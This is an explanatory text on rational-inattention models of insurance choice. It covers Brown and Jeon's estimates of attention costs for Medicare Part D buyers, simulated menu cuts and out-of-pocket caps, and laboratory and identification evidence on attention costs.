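Now suppose the government makes the plans more alike, so that the better one has a smaller advantage. The last column of the table shows what an analyst would predict by assuming the share stays at 25 percent.

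| Difference in value | Overall share | Chance of choosing the plan when it is better | Same chance if the share stayed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | 71% | 71% |
| $100 | 9% | 21% | 48% |
| $80 | 0 | 0 | 43% |

When the difference is $80 or less, the buyer picks the favourite without looking at either plan. An ordinary logit model doesn't capture this. It can include a constant for each plan, which has the same effect as the share, but an analyst estimates these constants under the old policy and then holds them fixed.

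The two models also make different predictions about adding a plan to the menu. Suppose a market has two equally popular plans and an insurer adds a copy of one of them. The ordinary logit predicts that the original and its copy will together take two thirds of the market. Inattentive buyers who know that the two plans are the same ignore the copy, so the pair keeps half. When buyers are inattentive, a new plan can also make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in any model with random tastes and full information. For instance, a plan that is excellent for some people and terrible for others gives buyers a reason to find out which group they are in, and some then discover that an older plan suits them.

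### Drug insurance for older Americans

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65, covers prescription drugs through private plans known as Part D. Buyers can easily find a plan's premium, but it is much harder for them to work out what they will pay at the pharmacy, because that depends on the drugs they will need and on the plan's deductible, copayments and list of covered drugs. In a 2006 survey, 73 percent of older people called the drug benefit too complicated and 68 percent wanted fewer plans.

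Brown and Jeon use Medicare records from 2010 to 2015. They keep only people who had to choose a plan because they were new to the programme or their old plan was no longer available. This leaves out those who stay in a plan from habit. The main sample has 206,851 choices by 90,187 people, who had about 26 plans to choose from. Brown and Jeon estimate a person's expected out-of-pocket costs under every plan on their menu by applying the plan's rules to the drug use of similar people.

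The average person paid a premium of $674 and another $672 out of pocket. That was $601 a year more than they would have paid under the cheapest plan available to them (Brown and Jeon 2023, working paper). The $601 is not all overspending, since a more expensive plan may carry less risk or offer better service.

### Do buyers learn more when more is at stake?

Brown and Jeon measure a person's stakes by the standard deviation of expected out-of-pocket costs across the plans on that person's menu, which averages $227. The stakes are high for someone who takes an expensive drug that only some plans cover. They can be low for someone who is very ill, because all plans may cost them about the same once they reach the limit for catastrophic coverage.

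When the stakes are low, a buyer can do well by picking a plan with a low premium. This shortcut fails more often as the stakes rise, even though buyers do more research. Once the stakes are high enough, buyers learn so much that their choices improve again. The model therefore predicts that the chance of choosing the cheapest plan first falls and then rises with the stakes, whereas an ordinary logit model predicts that it only rises.

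The data show the predicted U shape. Sicker people may differ from healthier people in other ways, so Brown and Jeon also compare the same person's choices in different years. In this comparison, the turning point is at stakes of about $355, and the initial fall is too small to distinguish from chance, although Brown and Jeon call all the estimates highly significant in the working paper. The pattern is clearer when they split the stakes into five groups. People in the fourth group are 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose the cheapest plan than people in the lowest group. For people in the highest group, the difference from the lowest group is only 0.9 points.

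As further evidence, buyers give premiums less weight when their stakes are higher, by about 7 percent for each additional $100. The choice rule explains this because a premium affects both a plan's value and its overall share. Buyers who expect to do little research lean towards plans with low premiums from the start, so the share depends heavily on the premium. Buyers who expect to do a lot of research need this shortcut less. The effect is less than half as large when Brown and Jeon compare the same person over time, but it does not disappear. Changes in a person's health could also change their tastes from year to year, so none of this evidence proves that attention is the cause.

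### Inferring the cost of attention from premiums

A buyer who cannot work out a plan's out-of-pocket costs may make the same choices as one who doesn't care about them. Brown and Jeon distinguish the two by assuming that a fully informed buyer would care equally about a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected out-of-pocket costs. Under this assumption, if buyers respond less to expected out-of-pocket costs than to premiums, it must be because they know less about those costs.

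Let r be the weight on premiums divided by the weight on out-of-pocket costs, and let σ be the standard deviation that represents buyers' uncertainty before they do any research. The formula in the published *Supplement to "Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice"* is

λ = (√6/π)·σ·(r − 1)/√(2r − 1).

If premiums and out-of-pocket costs get equal weight (r = 1), information is free (λ = 0). If uncertainty is $227, λ is about $100 when premiums get twice the weight of out-of-pocket costs, and about $200 when they get four times the weight.

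No one observes σ, however, so Brown and Jeon assume that buyers know how much the plans on their menu vary, but not which plan is which. If buyers were twice as uncertain as this assumes, the same choices would imply twice the cost of information. Under three other assumptions about buyers' initial beliefs, the average cost estimate rises from 2.5 to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the model's units. Brown and Jeon therefore regard their results as lower bounds.

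In the full model, buyers also have to research each plan's risk and quality rating. Attention costs rise with age but stop rising at about 84, perhaps because the oldest people get help from their families. These costs are higher in rural areas and lower for people with more experience of Part D.

With full information, buyers would choose plans with premiums $72 higher and out-of-pocket costs $112 lower. They would still spend $538 more than the cheapest plan costs, compared with $569 now, so in the model inattention explains only a small part of the apparent overspending. But the total gain from full information is $412 per person per year. About $40 of this is lower spending, $127 is the value of research buyers no longer need to do, and the rest comes from plans that are safer, better or closer to their tastes.

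The estimated average research cost is $127. In a 2007 survey, buyers said they spent three hours on average considering plans, so the estimate comes to about $42 an hour. Brown and Jeon find this reasonable, though it may seem high, because buyers also have to think about their future health and learn the terminology.

### Fewer plans, or a cap on costs

Brown and Jeon simulate two ways of simplifying the choice. In the first, a regulator ranks the plans by their average value to people of each age and removes the lowest-ranked ones. In the second, it limits what anyone can pay out of pocket in a year. They compare the results with those from three models in which people's information does not respond to policy. In the full-information model, people give all costs the same weight. In the coverage model, they ignore out-of-pocket costs and consider only features such as the deductible. In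 the fixed-weight model, they give out-of-pocket costs a fixed weight that is lower than the weight on premiums. The table shows the change in welfare in dollars per person per year.

| Model | Worst 10% of plans removed | Worst 25% removed | $15,000 cap | $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | −4 | −19 | +167 | +351 |
| Coverage features | −2 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed weights | −2 | −7 | +37 | +73 |
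| Chosen attention | +22 | +55 | +193 | +386 |

A shorter menu helps only in the model where buyers choose how much attention to pay. Of the $55 gain, $43 comes from lower research costs and $12 from better choices. The $43 is about a third of what buyers spend on research, and they save it only if they know that the regulator has removed the poor plans, since otherwise they would have no reason to research less.

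The gain is largest when the regulator removes about a quarter of the plans. If it removes more, too many people lose a plan that suited them. If the regulator could give each person their own shortlist, the best shortlist would leave out more than three quarters of the plans.

The estimated gain from a $5,000 cap is five times as large under chosen attention as under fixed weights, mostly because the two models value out-of-pocket savings differently. The fixed-weight model treats buyers' low weight on out-of-pocket costs as a taste, so it counts a dollar saved at the pharmacy as only about 19 cents. An analyst who held attention fixed but counted the whole dollar would come much closer to the chosen-attention estimate of $386. The response of attention explains little of the gap, since saved research is worth only about $12. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that it matters whether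 economists interpret a low weight as a taste or a mistake, but much weaker evidence about the difference between given and acquired information.

Most of the $386 is also simply money that insurers lose, because the simulation keeps premiums fixed. Brown and Jeon therefore try a version in which all premiums rise by enough to cover the insurers' losses. Welfare still rises in their model but falls in the others. (Part D has had an actual cap since 2025, initially at $2,000.)

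Insurers might respond in other ways that the simulations leave out, such as offering different plans. *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (2015) shows that helping people choose can reduce welfare. Better-informed buyers choose plans that fit their expected costs, so generous plans attract more people who are expensive to insure. Premiums for those plans then rise, and some healthier people who would have benefited from the extra cover leave them.

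### Tests with known answers

Brown and Jeon assume that buyers weigh the benefit of research against its cost, and that the cost is proportional to mutual information. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions, because the experimenter knows which option is best in each trial.

In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) provide a test of the first assumption. The test has two parts and assumes nothing about the form of the cost. The first part requires people to make good use of what they know. Someone who chooses A mostly when B is better fails the test, because they could gain by switching the two.

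The second part concerns how people divide their attention between tasks. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time when a correct answer pays $10, but only 70 percent of the time when it pays $20. The expected rewards total $22 ($8 plus $14). The person could have raised this to $23 ($7 plus $16) with the same total effort by swapping the attention given to the two tasks, so no cost of attention can explain this behaviour.

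If the person is instead right 70 percent of the time for $10 and 80 percent of the time for $20, the behaviour passes the test. The person chose the extra 10 percentage points of accuracy when they were worth $2 (10 percent of $20) but not when they were worth $1 (10 percent of $10), so their cost must be between $1 and $2. Choices at more levels of reward narrow this range, but without further assumptions they don't give an exact cost.

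In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) apply tests of this kind. Participants saw a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue, and chose among options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. Counting carefully took effort, and the experimenters varied the reward for a correct choice. Participants paid more attention when the reward was higher, as the theory predicts.

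However, the results did not fit a cost proportional to mutual information. Under the choice rule with equal shares, doubling the reward doubles the log odds of being right. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time for $10 should be right 84 percent for $20, but people in perception experiments often improve by less.

Mutual information also implies that only payoffs matter. If the right answer depends on whether most balls are red, telling 51 red balls from 49 should be as easy as telling 70 from 30. This follows from the invariance property that made markets with inattentive buyers efficient. Dean and Neligh find that the best-fitting model allows some situations to be harder to tell apart than others and responses to rewards to be more flexible.

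People may also balance the costs and benefits of attention better in some settings than in others. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) uses millions of online chess moves to weigh the benefit of thinking longer about a move against having less time later. Skilled players get the balance right, but weaker players spend too long on their moves. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) ask how much people would pay to make a task easier. People offer more when accuracy pays more, but the increase is smaller than it would be if they correctly understood their own attention costs. If insurance buyers also misjudge these costs, they may do too much or too little research by their own standards. A shorter menu could then be worth more or less to them than the model implies.

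### How the cost function changes a forecast

In the earlier example, two plans look equally good beforehand, but one is $200 better, and the buyer chooses it 88 percent of the time. Many attention cost functions fit this accuracy but lead to different forecasts. The table compares a cost of $100 per unit of mutual information with a cost proportional to the fourth power of the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50 percent. Buyers respond less to the stakes under the second cost. The table also includes a buyer with fixed accuracy and no attention cost.

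| Attention | Accuracy if the difference falls to $100 | Gain from this fall | Gain from free, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of mutual information | 73% | $19 | $57 |
| Cost with a weaker response | 80% | $16 | $43 |
| Fixed accuracy | 88% | $12 | $24 |

The envelope argument explains these differences. Each extra dollar of difference between the plans raises the buyer's total loss by a dollar times the probability of a mistake. The gain from reducing the difference from $200 to $100 is therefore $100 times the average probability of a mistake over that range. An economist who had seen people choose at both ends of the range could estimate this gain quite well with almost any cost function.

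The gain from full information depends on the mistakes people make at every difference between zero and $200. If few people in the data face small differences, their mistakes there have to be inferred from the cost function. For the same reason, Brown and Jeon's $412 estimate of the gain from full information probably depends more on their cost function than their estimates for moderate policies do.

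The cost function also affects how short the best menu is. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) points out that buyers have to learn both what each plan covers and what their own health will require. Suppose one plan has high coverage and the other has low coverage, and the buyer does not know which is which. Under the usual cost function, perfectly matching buyers to plans takes the same amount of information whether or not they already know their health risk, because either way each buyer only needs to learn whether to take the first plan or the second.

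In Engh's cost function, learning about one's health has an extra cost. If λ is $100 and identifying a plan costs half as much per unit as matching it to the buyer's health, perfect matching costs $35 for someone who knows their risk and $69 for someone who does not. A specialised plan is then less useful, because its potential buyers incur a cost to find out that it suits them. Engh concludes that the best menu could be shorter than Brown and Jeon find.

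Another of their assumptions may work in the same direction. They treat the hidden values of different plans as independent, so every additional plan gives buyers a new chance of a good match. Real plans are often near copies of each other, and removing one might do harm only if it is the last of its kind. Measuring how much this changes the best menu would require a new estimate with different assumptions.

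### Showing plans in the proportions in which people choose them

A regulator may be able to improve matters without estimating any of this. Engh considers a designer, such as a comparison website, that can change how often buyers see each kind of plan. Buyers start from what they see and spend effort to filter out what they don't want. The designer should show a kind of plan more often if its share of choices exceeds its share of exposure, and less often if it is smaller.

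Suppose that half of the plans buyers see have high coverage, but 70 percent of buyers choose a high-coverage plan. Buyers are spending effort to find these plans. If filtering costs $100 per unit of information, raising the share of high-coverage plans on display to 70 percent saves each buyer about $8, even if they choose as before. They can also adjust their choices, which can only increase the gain.

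Like the sufficient-statistics method for sales taxes, this rule lets the designer use a few measurements, exposure and choice shares, instead of a full model. Buyers have already weighed each plan's value against the effort of finding it, so their choices contain the information about value that the designer lacks. The rule also explains why people sometimes buy a plan that is worse in every respect. If two plans are equally visible and one is always $200 worse, 12 percent of people choosing between them still pick the worse one, because ruling it out completely would take too much effort.

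The rule assumes that buyers make the best of their situation. If a misleading advertisement has made a bad plan popular, a designer following the rule would make that plan even more visible. Buyers may also differ in how hard they find it to search. The designer should then give more weight to the choices of those who find it hardest, which would again require estimating that difficulty. Insurers might also change their plans in response.

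### What choices cannot reveal

In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) observes that ordinary choice data reflect both what people want and what they perceive. Brown and Jeon can separate the two only by assuming that people value a dollar of premiums and a dollar of out-of-pocket costs equally, which the data cannot confirm. For example, someone who dislikes monthly bills might care more about premiums even with full information, and Brown and Jeon would wrongly attribute this to the effort of learning about out-of-pocket costs.

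A harder problem arises when people differ in their tastes as well as in what they know. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) study it in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*. In their model, each person knows part of a plan's value, such as its price, and can learn about the rest. If the measured characteristics of plans and people vary enough, researchers can infer from choices how some of these characteristics affect payoffs, attention costs and initial beliefs, without knowing exactly what those beliefs were.

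If people differ only in ways that the researcher can measure, the researcher can infer even their initial beliefs from their choices. If their tastes also differ in unmeasured ways, this requires assuming that their beliefs are close to the truth. Without that assumption, a researcher who sees many people avoid a good plan cannot tell whether they dislike it or wrongly expected it to be bad. This matters for policy because information could help people who are mistaken about the plan but not those who dislike it. When nobody chooses a plan, the researcher also learns little about how far it was from being worth considering.

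*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses another source of evidence, cases in which learning about the options takes no effort. People then pick the best option for them, so their choices reveal their tastes directly. The method works best if information in some markets is so clear that learning takes almost no effort, which is unlikely for drug insurance.

Researchers can also use the arrival of a new plan to estimate how hard it is for people to identify plans, relative to matching them to their health. In Engh's model, a new plan changes the odds that people choose one existing plan over another. The estimate compares this change among people in the same state of health with the change in the whole market. If the logarithm of the odds changes by 0.4 overall and by 0.3 within each health group, the relative difficulty is 0.25. The method fails if the new plan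 makes one of the old ones less visible. When tastes differ in ways the researcher cannot see, the method also needs data on individuals, because market shares alone can give the wrong estimate.

Even perfect data on choices do not determine the scale of the attention cost, because people would choose exactly as before if every plan became twice as valuable and attention twice as costly. A price in dollars solves this problem, but only for people who respond to prices as the model assumes. A separate measure of effort, such as the time buyers spend comparing plans, would help check whether the savings from a shorter menu are real.
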